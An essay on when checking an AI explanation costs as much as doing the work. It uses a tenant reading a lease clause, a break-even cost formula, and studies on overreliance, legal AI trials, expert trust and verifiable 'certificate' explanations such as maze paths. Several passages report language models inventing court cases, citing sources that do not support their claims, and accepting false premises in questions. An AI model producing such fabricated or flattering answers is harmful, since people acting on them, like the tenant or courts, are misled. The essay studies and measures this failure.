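# When checking an AI explanation costs as much as working it out yourself

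## What it costs to check an AI explanation

A language model is an AI system that produces text or code in reply to a request. People ask language models to explain leases, blood tests, program code and lecture notes, and some of the explanations are wrong. Anyone who plans to act on an explanation has to find out whether it is right. The checking cost is the time and expertise this takes, and it can use up everything the tool saved. The net value of using the AI, which can be negative, is what a person gains over doing the work alone after accounting for asking, checking, fixing the errors they find and any damage from the errors they miss.

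Suppose a woman is about to sign a five-year lease on a shop. One clause lets her leave at the third anniversary if she gives six months' notice and has "materially complied" with the rest of the lease. She asks a language model what the clause means and gets four clear paragraphs that cite a court case. According to the answer, one late rent payment will not stop her from leaving, because the word "materially" excuses small breaches. She has never read a lease before, and if she trusts the answer and it is wrong, she could owe two more years' rent.

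### What a check can establish

A solicitor could tell the tenant whether one late payment would keep her in the lease, but a plain yes or no wouldn't tell her whether the AI's reasons support its conclusion. An answer can be right even when the case it cites concerns something else. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026), a paper on how readers come to treat AI-written interpretations as settled, cites a 2023 study by Liu and co-authors of search engines that write their own answers. Citations in the text made the answers look trustworthy but did not adequately support the claims. The reasons matter to the tenant because she will rely on them when her situation changes slightly, for example if she is behind on the service charge and not the rent.

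She may also want to know whether she has understood the clause. Her own sense of having understood is a poor guide, so the way to find out is to give her a new case and see whether she gets it right. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how the language model GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, once without the model's own explanations and once with them. With the explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. They were trying to understand a model rather than a lease, so the figures don't carry over, but the gap between confidence and accuracy is a reason to test her understanding and ignore how sure she feels. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found a similar gap when readers judged whether answers were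 correct. Longer explanations made them more confident in an answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Ways of checking

The easiest check is to compare the explanation with what the reader already knows. A property lawyer might spot a bad reading of the clause in seconds. The lawyer is an expert and the tenant a novice only in the sense that the lawyer knows a lot about the subject and the tenant knows little.

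In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) tested when this sort of check helps. Their 200 participants read short biographies and picked each person's profession from five options while seeing a simple classifier's prediction. About half of them also saw highlights on the words that had weighed most in the prediction. The study counted a decision as hard when people working without AI disagreed about it. On easy biographies, the highlights reduced overreliance, meaning that people accepted fewer wrong predictions. The benefit shrank as the decisions got harder, and on the hardest ones people with highlights agreed with wrong predictions slightly more often than people without them. Highlighted words give much less information than a paragraph of reasons from a language model, so the result transfers only by analogy. But the researchers suggest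 that people unsure of the answer had nothing to compare the prediction with, and that mechanism would apply to prose as well.

If the tenant has no answer of her own, she can turn to a source, such as a textbook or the judgment that the model cited. She then has to find the right source and understand it, which is harder than it looks. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people a table of greenhouse gas emissions from a company report, together with a value that an AI had supposedly taken from it. The researchers had written the values themselves and included deliberate errors. Participants corrected 82% of the spelling and digit errors and about 77% of the values taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules, even though the table and a summary of the rules were on the screen the whole time. The share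 of errors that a person notices is that person's detection rate, and here it depended far more on the kind of error than on access to the source.

Finding the source is a separate difficulty. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer six factual questions with a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. Participants could open a web search with one click, but they still relied too much on the chatbot. Those who consulted another AI source tended to score higher, while those who used ordinary web search did not, perhaps because web pages conflict on these questions. Participants chose where to look, so the result does not establish that asking a second chatbot improves accuracy.

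A reader can test some explanations. A programmer can run the code, and a student can put numbers into the formula. But the reader needs a case where she would recognise the right outcome, and the test covers only the cases she tries. The tenant could test the explanation of the clause only by giving notice in the third year and waiting for the landlord's reply. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the cost of verifying a task separately from the cost of automating it. In that model, shortening this kind of delay in feedback widens the range of work that people can afford to verify.

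The tenant could also read about leases until she can interpret the clause herself, then compare her interpretation with the AI's. That takes about as much work as if she had never asked. Most checks mix these methods, starting with a skim and going deeper if something looks odd. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) describes the same range of effort for scientific papers, where a skim settles some points and others require working through the logic of the argument. It adds that every new reader has to repeat the work. Ten shopkeepers who get the same explanation of the same standard lease will each check it separately, unless one of them shares the result.

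### The cost condition

Whether the tool saves time comes down to a sum. Let T be the time the work takes alone, a the time spent asking the AI, and c the time spent checking its answer. The answer contains an error with probability p, and the person notices an error, if there is one, with probability d, the detection rate. Repairing a noticed error takes time r. An unnoticed one does damage L, converted into minutes so that it can stand in the same sum. Using the AI pays when

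a + c + p·d·r + p·(1 − d)·L < T

The left side is what the person can expect to spend when using the AI. They ask and check every time, make repairs in a fraction p·d of cases, and suffer the loss in a fraction p·(1 − d). The net value is T minus the left side.

In an invented example, a property lawyer could interpret the clause alone in 60 minutes and the tenant in 300. For both, asking the AI takes 5 minutes, one answer in ten is wrong, and an unnoticed error adds 300 minutes. Repair means redoing the work, so r equals T. The lawyer catches 80% of errors and the tenant 15%, which is about the rate at which statistics learners caught errors planted in a chatbot's answers in one experiment.

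| Minutes | Lawyer, 20-minute check | Lawyer, 55-minute check | Tenant, 20-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking and checking | 25 | 60 | 25 |
| Expected repair | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Expected loss from missed errors | 6 | 6 | 25.5 |
| Total with the AI | 35.8 | 70.8 | 55 |
| Working alone | 60 | 60 | 300 |

The lawyer gains 24 minutes if the check takes 20. If an equally good answer takes 55 minutes to check, because the cited judgment is long or the clause has to agree with six others, she loses almost 11 minutes and would have done better not to ask.

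The tenant misses 85% of the errors and still comes out 245 minutes ahead, because working alone would take her so long that there is room for a good deal of expected damage. Her gain disappears only if an unnoticed error sets her back more than about 3,180 minutes, or 53 hours. For the lawyer, the threshold is 1,510 minutes. On these numbers, the person who is worse at catching errors can tolerate more damaging ones, so a low detection rate alone doesn't show that AI explanations help only people who already know the subject. The stakes must also be high, or the novice must have a quicker way to get the answer. Two years' rent on a shop may well be worth more than 53 hours of the tenant's time, in which case she should not sign on the strength of a 20-minute check.

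The saving also assumes that the tenant would otherwise have spent the 300 minutes reading about leases. If she would simply have signed, the explanation saves her no time, and the relevant comparison is between signing with an explanation that may be wrong and signing with none. If she wanted to understand leases, a correct answer that taught her nothing still leaves her with that to learn.

She can use the same sum to decide whether to check at all. Without the check, the expected total is a + p·L, so checking is worthwhile when p·d·(L − r) is greater than c. For the lawyer, that means when L is above 310 minutes, and for the tenant, with her 15%, above about 1,630. At the example's loss of 300 minutes, both would do better to accept the answer unchecked, for an expected total of 35 minutes. With the check, the total is 35.8 minutes for the lawyer and 55 for the tenant. This uncomfortable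 result depends heavily on estimating the loss correctly.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) reaches nearly the same expression from a fuller model, in which a worker chooses how much to delegate to an AI and how hard to check its work. Further checking becomes harder and finds fewer errors, since a reader catches the obvious ones early and then has to recompute, cross-check or consult a specialist. The worker's best choice is generally to delegate everything or nothing, so a tiny difference in the ability to detect errors can lead one worker to do everything by hand and a near-identical colleague to delegate everything. Failure may also matter less to the worker than to the employer. In the paper's illustrative case, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. A worker who is poor at checking may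 then rationally delegate and barely check, even though the quality of the work falls and the institution bears the larger loss.

False alarms add time that the basic condition leaves out. If a person rejects a correct answer with probability f and then redoes the work, the left side of the condition grows by (1 − p)·f·r. With f at 10%, the lawyer's total rises from 35.8 to 41.2 minutes and the tenant's from 55 to 82. The false alarm rate may be higher than 10%. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, only 21% of participants correctly handled a table value that was right but looked wrong to anyone who did not know the two rival methods of counting emissions from purchased electricity.

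People also make mistakes when they work alone, which raises the right side. If q is the probability that the tenant misreads the lease without noticing, working alone costs T + q·L. She may also misread it when she redoes a faulty answer, but that is a small correction. Once q passes about 9%, the AI is the better choice for her however large L becomes, because she would make the same mistake at least as often by herself. For someone who has never read a lease, 9% does not seem high. Both options may still be poor, and when the stakes are high, the sensible comparison is with the solicitor's fee.

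### Why checking is hard to budget

The condition treats c and d as known, but in practice the reader chooses c without knowing what d will result. Karen Feigh's essay *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (November 2026) calls the time and mental energy spent deciding whether an output is accurate and appropriate the "verification burden". Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, traces the problem to a bind David Woods described in 1985, in which the automation has practical authority over the work but a human remains responsible for it.

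Checking is difficult partly because it is hard to know when to stop. Someone writing a letter can generally tell when it is finished, but someone checking it doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like. If they find nothing in half an hour, the letter may be sound or they may have looked in the wrong places. Errors don't noticeably slow readers down, either. In the emissions experiment, people spent an average of 54 seconds on screens with a wrong value and 55 seconds on screens with a right one.

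Errors in AI explanations are harder to catch when they are rare, and Feigh compares the checker to an airport screener. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, recount the classic finding that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when one in a hundred did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 29 publications on the effect. They found that people became more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, but their ability to tell a target from a non-target did not reliably change. The data did not show a smaller shift among professional screeners and radiologists than among novices.

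These studies tested searches of pictures, so the percentages may not hold for prose. If the pattern does carry over, p and d are linked, and readers will miss a larger share of errors as models improve and errors get rarer. They will still miss fewer errors in total. In a thousand images, the classic figures imply 35 missed targets when targets are common and 3 when they are rare. But checking becomes less worthwhile. If only one answer in a hundred is wrong, the lawyer's 20-minute check is worth doing only when an unnoticed error would waste more than 2,560 minutes, even if she stays as sharp as before. Urging people to try harder can also increase false alarms. When Kunar and colleagues falsely told participants that they were missing far more cancers than most people do, misses fell but false alarms rose.

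Fluent writing removes a cue that readers might otherwise use. Feigh cites research in which material that is easy to read seems more credible. However, *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* notes that while repeating a statement reliably makes people believe it more, other ways of making it easy to process, such as stronger visual contrast, have given mixed results. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) provides a more direct test. Its readers gave fluent false texts an average score of 6.28 and true ones 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The fluency of the false texts may not have persuaded anyone, but nothing in them made readers suspicious.

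Finding an error does not end the work, since the correction needs checking too. Feigh adds that people fix fewer mistakes when fixing takes more effort, citing the emissions experiment. Participants in that experiment who had to supply the right value whenever they rejected one did let more errors through, but they also raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for those who only had to object, though the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. The small extra effort seems to have discouraged bad objections as well as good ones.

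Yazan and colleagues found little sign that people check more when an answer looks doubtful, as they would if they followed anything like the cost condition. Checking depended mostly on participants' prior trust in chatbots, and some participants checked regardless of the question while others never did. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports an experiment at Boston University in which students were warned that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. Students warned about summaries checked them more often, but the warning about mathematics made no significant difference. Invented cases still appear in court filings, even though judges and others have warned lawyers about them.

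Experience should correct these habits, and in some cases it does. Programmers in trials can time how long they spend asking, checking and repairing. The errors that a person misses leave no such record. The tenant with a wrong reading of her clause won't find out until the third year, when the landlord refuses her notice. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used 27,000 chat transcripts to compare practised users with novices, meaning people unskilled with AI, whatever they knew about the subject. The practised users ran into more failures, but mostly ones they could see and partly recover from. Novices more often had conversations that seemed to end well but had missed the mark. Someone in that position will overestimate how often she catches errors, because she doesn't count the ones she missed.

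## The argument that AI explanations help only people who already know the subject

On the invented numbers above, the tenant with the lease gained more from the AI than the property lawyer did. One argument against AI explanations implies that this can't be right. The tenant can't tell a good reading of the clause from a bad one, so she shouldn't act on either. The lawyer can tell them apart, but she could have read the clause herself. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

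1. Where mistakes matter, nobody should rely on an explanation they have not checked.
2. Checking an explanation takes the knowledge that the explanation was meant to supply.
3. Anyone who has that knowledge could have produced the explanation at a similar cost.

If all three hold, people who need the tool cannot use it safely, and people who can use it safely gain little.

Plato's *Meno* (80d–e) raises an old form of this puzzle. Meno asks Socrates how anyone can look for something without knowing what it is, and how they would recognise it if they found it. Socrates then asks a slave boy who has never studied geometry to double the area of a square. The boy suggests doubling the side, but he counts squares in the drawing and sees that this gives four times the area. He next tries one and a half times the side and sees, again by counting, that this is also too big. Socrates concludes that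 the soul remembers what it knew before birth. Whether or not he is right, the boy could reject wrong answers before he had the right one.

The same reply applies to the modern argument, which holds only if checking an explanation takes the same knowledge as writing it. If checking takes less, some people can check explanations they could not have written, and they may gain a lot from them.

### Lawyers and the duty to check everything

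In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), Yuvaraj defends a version of the argument for legal practice. Lawyers owe duties of honesty to their clients and the courts, and AI systems make things up and don't show how they reached an answer. Any time a lawyer saves by using AI is therefore matched by a need to check the output by hand, and the net value is often negligible. According to the paper's conclusion, which Above the Law quotes, people grossly overestimate the value of AI to legal practice because they underestimate the cost of verification. Yuvaraj's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025) calls the paradox a hypothesis and applies it to research, drafting and document review.

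Yuvaraj accepts that lawyers can check AI's work but claims that checking uses up the time AI saves them. It isn't obvious why faster drafting should make checking take longer. Yuvaraj argues that mistakes do more harm as people trust AI more, but this makes checking more important without making a citation slower to look up. In the cost condition, checking time limits the saving but doesn't cancel it. Suppose a memo takes five hours, two of them spent reading the judgments it cites. A careful lawyer has to read those judgments whoever drafts the memo, so AI could still save up to three hours, less the time lost to problems that only AI causes.

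In Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner similarly objects that lawyers already check memos from junior colleagues, and that Yuvaraj offers no data showing that cases found by AI take longer to verify than other cases. A British lawyer replied in the comments that invented cases obviously take longer, because someone can search for a long time before concluding that a case does not exist. Both have a point, and how much longer verification takes needs to be measured.

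Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, ran a randomised trial that bears on this argument. Needham (2025) describes the design in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*. In the trial, 127 law students at Michigan and Minnesota worked on six tasks that the researchers developed with practising lawyers, including a client email, a memo and a contract. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that works through a problem before answering, and two with Vincent, a legal tool that retrieves sources and bases its answers on them.

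Students using AI produced better work on four of the six tasks, and their productivity rose by 50% to 130% on five. LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives the time savings from an earlier version of the study as 14% to 37% with Vincent and 12% to 28% with o1-preview, again on five tasks. These savings already account for the time students spent on whatever checking they chose to do. The work improved mainly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, while the evidence on accuracy was mixed.

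The finished work of students using o1-preview contained 11 hallucinations, such as made-up cases. The work of students using Vincent contained 3, about as many as that of students without AI, so Vincent saved time with no visible increase in invented material. The o1-preview students handed in at most 254 pieces of work, so they produced roughly 3 extra hallucinations per hundred pieces. To cancel the time saved, each extra hallucination would have to waste about four to nine times as long as the whole task takes without AI. A made-up case in an internal memo might well waste less time than that, but one in a court filing could easily waste more.

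That is hard to reconcile with a general claim of negligible value. Yuvaraj could reply that the students had no client or judge, and that nobody made them check to the standard a court expects. Schwarcz also concedes, in *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* (2026), that reviewing and correcting AI work has in many contexts been slower than doing the work directly, particularly for highly skilled lawyers.

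Other trials suggest that weaker students often gain more, the reverse of what the argument predicts. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their work only slightly and unevenly. Where quality did improve, the least skilled gained most. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* summarises a later trial with about 100 students, in which revising with AI often improved weak memos and sometimes made strong ones worse. Students who had used AI to pull together the source material also did better on a later analysis that everyone wrote without AI, so they seem to have learned something from using it. These results may not apply to the tenant, though, because even a weak law student knows far more law.

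### The Futzing Fraction

Glyph (2025), in *The Futzing Fraction*, makes a related case about software and office work. Glyph, a programmer, uses "futzing" for the cycle of asking an AI, finding the answer wrong and asking again. The fraction is

FF = (W + I + C + E) / (P × H)

where W is the time it takes to write a request, I the wait for an answer, C the time spent checking it, and E the price of the request converted into working time. P is the probability that an answer is good enough to finish the task, and H is the time the task takes without AI. If P is one third, the user goes through the cycle three times on average, which is why P is in the denominator. A result above 1 means that the AI wastes time.

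Glyph tries numbers chosen to favor the AI. The task takes 45 minutes by hand, and each attempt with the AI takes 5 minutes to write, 1 to run and 5 to check, at a negligible price. The expected time with the AI, as a fraction of the time by hand, is 0.49 if half the answers are good enough, 0.73 if a third are, 0.98 if a quarter are and 1.22 if a fifth are.

The break-even point, just under one in four, is the same whether the user keeps asking or gives up after one try. In the second case, the user expects to spend about 11 + (1 − P) × 45 minutes, which is less than 45 minutes only when P is greater than 11/45.

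Unlike the cost condition, the fraction has no term for errors that the user misses. Glyph covers those separately with the example of Bob, a junior programmer who asks the AI questions he would once have asked Alice, a senior colleague. If Bob doesn't notice that an answer is wrong, he builds on it, and Alice later has to untangle his work as well as answer the original question. Glyph concludes that for any consequential task, the user must be "capable of independently doing the job".

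That requirement rests on the premise that only someone who could do the job can catch the errors, not on the formula. By the formula alone, novices should be the keenest users, because H is usually largest for people who are bad at the job and a large H makes the fraction smaller. Glyph supports the premise by pointing out that people often judge a speaker's competence by whether they use the right professional phrases. A language model has learned those phrases from expert writing and produces them whether or not the answer is right, so the user has to go back to primary sources every time. Whether that takes the ability to do the whole job is a separate question.

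### Relying on what you cannot check

People constantly rely on explanations they can't check. John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) discusses a physics article with 99 authors, none of whom could have vouched for all of it alone. Hardwig argues that it can be rational to believe something because you have good reason to think someone else has good evidence for it, even if you couldn't follow that evidence yourself. The tenant would be in that position with a solicitor. So the premise about unchecked explanations can't apply to every source, and its defenders need to show that she has less reason to trust an AI system than a solicitor.

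In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence the novice can use.

A novice who can't assess the content of two experts' arguments may still notice that one expert answers objections and the other dodges them. Language models produce a fluent answer to almost any objection, so she learns little from seeing one respond. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied 153 accounts that people had posted on Reddit about using AI for their own legal problems. Most did not mention any checking. The researchers conclude that people acted on the advice because it looked like a lawyer's work and reassured them.

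A novice can also ask whether other experts agree. According to Goldman, their agreement adds evidence only if they did not simply adopt the first expert's opinion. Two language models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes without either copying the other. In 15 of the Reddit accounts, people described comparing models, and one user made them "argue with each other". In 30 threads, people asked the forum about the AI's advice while they could still change course. Strangers on a forum may know little law, but their mistakes are probably less like the model's.

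Credentials and other appraisals by people who know the field also count. A solicitor's practising certificate is evidence of years of training that the tenant can't inspect. A model's pass in a bar exam doesn't carry the same information, because the model may fail at things that any human who passed could do. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, examined the New York court system's rules on AI and found that official approval means a tool is technically safe to use, not that it suits a particular legal task. The courts' interim policy declares general-purpose AI tools unsuitable for legal research and writing.

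Goldman's next kind of evidence concerns interests and biases. Unlike the landlord's agent, a language model earns no commission on the lease, although the company that sells it wants the tenant to keep using it. Williams also cites research showing that models tend to accept false premises in a question. If the tenant asks why one late payment won't matter, the model may give her a list of reasons even if the payment does matter.

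The last kind of evidence is a track record, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best. Someone who can't predict an eclipse can still see whether it happens when the astronomer said it would. An AI system could in principle have a far more informative record than a solicitor, because it answers the same kind of question thousands of times and somebody could count the errors. According to Williams, nobody has assembled such a record for legal work. Existing studies measure how often particular tools failed at one point in time, but not how serious the errors were or how easily users could catch them. A model's performance can also change while its version name stays the same. *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh and Surani, 2025) reports the much-quoted figure that commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. The tools dated from 2024, so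 the figure is old for this field.

Liability also matters, because a client can recover some of the loss if a solicitor gives her negligent advice. An unnoticed error therefore does her less damage in the cost condition. She will probably have no such claim over a chatbot's answer.

For the tenant, the premise currently holds, mostly because nobody has kept the right records. That could change without her learning any law. If someone showed that a system misread only one break clause in a thousand, she might reasonably rely on it and skip the check. Lawyers already have a similar rule, as Williams explains: a 2024 American Bar Association opinion allows less checking where earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on a tool. She can also use the explanation without relying on it, for instance by asking a solicitor what "materially" covers, which takes less time than a consultation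 about the whole lease.

### Whether checking takes the missing knowledge

Owens and colleagues state the premise about checking almost outright. They write that lay users "cannot assess whether AI-generated legal advice is legally correct", since that takes expertise, and these users turned to the tool because they lacked it. About 17% of the accounts reported independent checking, and others may have checked without mentioning it. But the figure is little evidence of how many people were able to check.

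The tenant can check a fair amount without legal training. She can look up whether the cited case exists, whether the quoted sentence appears in the judgment, and whether the notice period in the explanation matches the one in her lease. Recognising something is also easier than recalling it, so a lawyer who has forgotten a rule may know it when she sees it. But this doesn't help the tenant, who never learned the subject. If a statement about leases feels familiar to her, that is no evidence that it is true.

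Her checks would also miss the worst errors. *Who Checks the Citations* (2026) tested software on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs, with citation errors added by the researchers. The best system scored 68.8% on a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that were right. It had most trouble with citations that misrepresent what a case says. If dedicated software struggles with these, the tenant won't catch many of them by confirming that a case exists. Omissions are even harder to catch. Williams points out that nothing in an answer shows what is missing from it, and that the only way to find out is to redo the work. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports that when experienced public defenders put 100 queries to Google's NotebookLM, 66% of the answers had problems, including a failure to deal with nuances of the legal context. The defenders could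 see these problems, but a defendant reading the same answers probably could not.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a person can safely accept a claim whose supporting argument they could not have produced. The person asks about one detail at a time and checks it using what the language model supplies. They reject the claim as soon as one check fails. Each passed check adds evidence, and they accept the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance. If they run out of time first, they reject it.

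The guarantees depend on four conditions:

- Each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model answers.
- The person carries out each check correctly with at least a known probability.
- When the claim is true, the model usually supplies details that are good enough to pass.
- The person has the time and attention for enough checks to reach the threshold.

Suppose a false claim passes a correctly performed check with probability at most q, and the person performs the check correctly with probability at least c. A false claim then passes the check, as the person actually performs it, with probability at most

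1 − c(1 − q)

and it survives n checks with at most that probability raised to the power n. True claims are at risk as well, because either party can slip. If the model's details are adequate with probability a, the guaranteed chance that a true claim survives is only (a·c)ⁿ. More checks make it less likely that the person accepts something false and more likely that they reject something true.

The paper's running example is a conference timetable that a model claims is free of clashes. An organiser who could never have built the timetable can easily see whether one speaker's two sessions overlap. But if there are 100 requirements and she picks them at random, each pick may have only a 1% chance of hitting the clash. If she checks correctly 90% of the time, she needs more than 300 passed checks to keep her chance of accepting a faulty timetable to 5%. Going through the whole list twice would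 be better, because it takes 200 checks and, if her slips are independent, misses a single clash 1% of the time. If any fault showed up in half of the possible checks, six random checks would be enough.

So the premise fails for some questions, but only those with a definite answer and checks that reliably expose mistakes. The researchers exclude contested judgments. The tenant's notice period qualifies, but whether a court would treat one late payment as a material breach does not, because there is no complete list of requirements to sample from and no fixed record to compare the answer with.

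Nobody has yet tried the method on people. In simulations looser than the formal procedure, a weaker language model did the checking. With one pair of models and a set of graduate-level science questions, it accepted 15% of the stronger model's wrong first answers unchanged and 67% of its right ones. On a much harder exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones, so its approval was no longer useful. This is roughly what the premise predicts for a checker that knows too little about the subject, although a second pair of models did better on the same exam.

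### Finding an answer and confirming it

People who know the subject may still save time, because finding an answer can be much harder than confirming it. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested this on work that everyone in the study was trained to do unaided. A court can rule by default against a person who doesn't respond to a debt lawsuit, but a reviewer must first confirm that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. In Los Angeles the file averages about 55 pages. The reviewer checks, for example, that the complaint gives a date of last payment, that sworn evidence supports the date and that the claim is not too old.

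The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and had each review 12 cases. Some worked alone, while others had an AI assistant that gave a verdict on each requirement and quoted supporting passages, all of which the software had located in the file. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster, saving about 13 seconds per requirement. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but also accepted some that unassisted students avoided.

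The assistant saved the students the most time, 30% or more, when they had to search many pages for a particular fact. It saved 7% when the evidence was in one obvious place and 18% when the question required more reasoning, but neither difference was statistically significant. Someone who knows the law on old debts still has to find which of 55 pages contains the date, and the premise that experts could produce the answer with similar effort leaves out that search. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues found something similar with 206 law students in *Building a Better Lawyer*. AI highlighting in legal complaints cut the time the students needed by 30%, while AI summaries, as Worledge and colleagues note, saved them none.

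The premise is much stronger when there is little to search for. To check an AI's reading of a single clause, the property lawyer has to read the clause and form her own view of it, which is the work she was trying to avoid. Checking for omissions is no easier if the only way to find them is to redo the work.

### Which premise each case tests

Mazes and machine-checked proofs test whether people who could find an answer themselves benefit from only having to check it. They also show that checking an answer can take little subject knowledge when it comes with a certificate. The experiments with questions about documents test whether a source passage can make up for knowledge the reader lacks.

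The statistics learners are the hardest test of the premise about checking, because they were using a chatbot to learn the subject they needed to know to catch its errors. The patients show what happens when readers can't check medical advice, and the doctors show whether medical knowledge is enough to catch the mistakes.

The case of the reverse engineers, among whom novices gained most, tests the conclusion that people who need the tool can't benefit from it. The case of programmers reviewing AI-written code tests whether checking takes an expert as much effort as doing the work. The cases of the business owners in Kenya and the students in the UK course test the premise about unchecked explanations, particularly whether people who rely on an answer have to do the checking themselves.

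## Mazes and machine-checked proofs: answers that come with a cheap check

Someone who has never solved a maze can still check a proposed path by looking for places where it crosses a wall. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, used mazes to study when explanations stop people from accepting an AI's mistakes. Most earlier experiments had found that explanations left overreliance unchanged or made it worse. The researchers suspected that the choice of tasks explained this. In one earlier experiment, people answered questions about a passage, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another, they judged the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation listed ingredients whose calories they still had to estimate and add up. When checking an answer takes as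 much effort as working it out, many people will do neither and accept the AI's answer.

### A line through the maze

Each maze had a starting point and four possible exits, and the participant had to pick the true one. A simulated AI suggested an exit. It was right exactly 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a highlighted line from the start to the suggested exit. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the line went through a wall. The study measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. Someone guessing at random would pick the same wrong exit as the AI 25% of the time.

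The five experiments had 731 participants. The first, with 340 people, used easy, medium and hard mazes that were 10, 25 and 50 squares a side. People who saw only the suggestion overrelied on it more on the medium mazes than on the easy ones. Adding the line made no difference on the easy mazes, as the researchers had predicted, and none on the medium ones, where they had expected it to help. On the hard mazes it reduced overreliance, and people picked the right exit more often.

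Other experiments varied how hard the explanation was to use. In one version, the AI gave directions in words ("left, up, right, up"), which the participant had to trace onto the maze. In another, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall. The less effort the explanation took, the more it reduced overreliance. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced overreliance. The last experiment measured how much money the explanations were worth to people, which was more when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read.

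These participants behaved roughly in line with the cost condition, unlike the chatbot users in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, whose checking depended mostly on how much they already trusted chatbots. The training may account for some of the difference. Before the test, the maze participants solved a few mazes alone and a few with the AI, and learned each time whether they had been right. They knew how long it took to solve a maze or follow a line, and that the AI made mistakes. People who ask a chatbot a question rarely know any of this.

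The result also looks like the opposite of the biography experiment, where highlighted words stopped helping on hard cases, but "hard" meant different things in the two experiments. People disagreed about the professions in the hard biographies, and looking longer at the highlighted words would not have settled the question. The hard maze is simply bigger, with 2,500 squares instead of 100. The rule about walls is the same, so the search gets much longer while each step of the check stays just as simple.

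### Why the line is a certificate

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) compares the highlighted line to a certificate in computer science. A certificate is something supplied with an answer that lets people check it with far less work than it took to find. The paper's example is graph colouring. A graph is a set of dots, some of them joined by lines, and the problem is to give each dot one of three colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. With 20 dots there are about 3.5 billion ways to assign the colours, and no known method is fast on every graph. But anyone given a finished colouring of a graph with 40 lines can check it by looking at each of the 40 lines once.

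This kind of certificate can prove an answer right but not wrong. A legal path proves that the exit can be reached, but a path through a wall proves only that this path is bad, since another may lead to the same exit. Likewise, a faulty colouring does not show that the graph has no proper colouring. Participants in the maze experiments could safely treat a broken line as a wrong answer because the researchers drew broken lines only for wrong answers. A real system might suggest the right exit but draw a faulty line to it. Even in the experiment, a broken line left three other exits and no hint about which was right, so finding the right one took about as long as solving the whole maze without help.

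A small change to the question can also make the certificate inadequate. Suppose a maze has three exits and the AI says which one is nearest. Fok and Weld expect that showing a path to that exit would not help much, since the reader would still have to search for the other two, but that showing the shortest paths to all three would. The three paths seem to help less than that if the maze has loops, because the reader can compare their lengths but can't tell from them whether there is a shorter route to any of the exits.

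### When explanations improve decisions

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Their standard is complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

They illustrate it with two people, Avery and Blake, who classify images with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Avery is right 80% of the time alone and Blake 50%. The AI's explanations let both of them see at once whether it is right, so they accept its good answers and do the rest themselves. If A is the AI's accuracy and h the person's, the team's accuracy is

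A + (1 − A)·h

This comes to 82% for Avery and 55% for Blake, so even a very bad AI helps both of them a little. The gain over working alone is A·(1 − h), which is larger for the weaker person. This goes against the argument that AI explanations help only people who already know the subject, but the result depends on Blake being able to check as well as Avery can. With the accuracy figures from the mazes, perfect checking would bring the team to about 97%, assuming people do as well as usual on the mazes the AI gets wrong.

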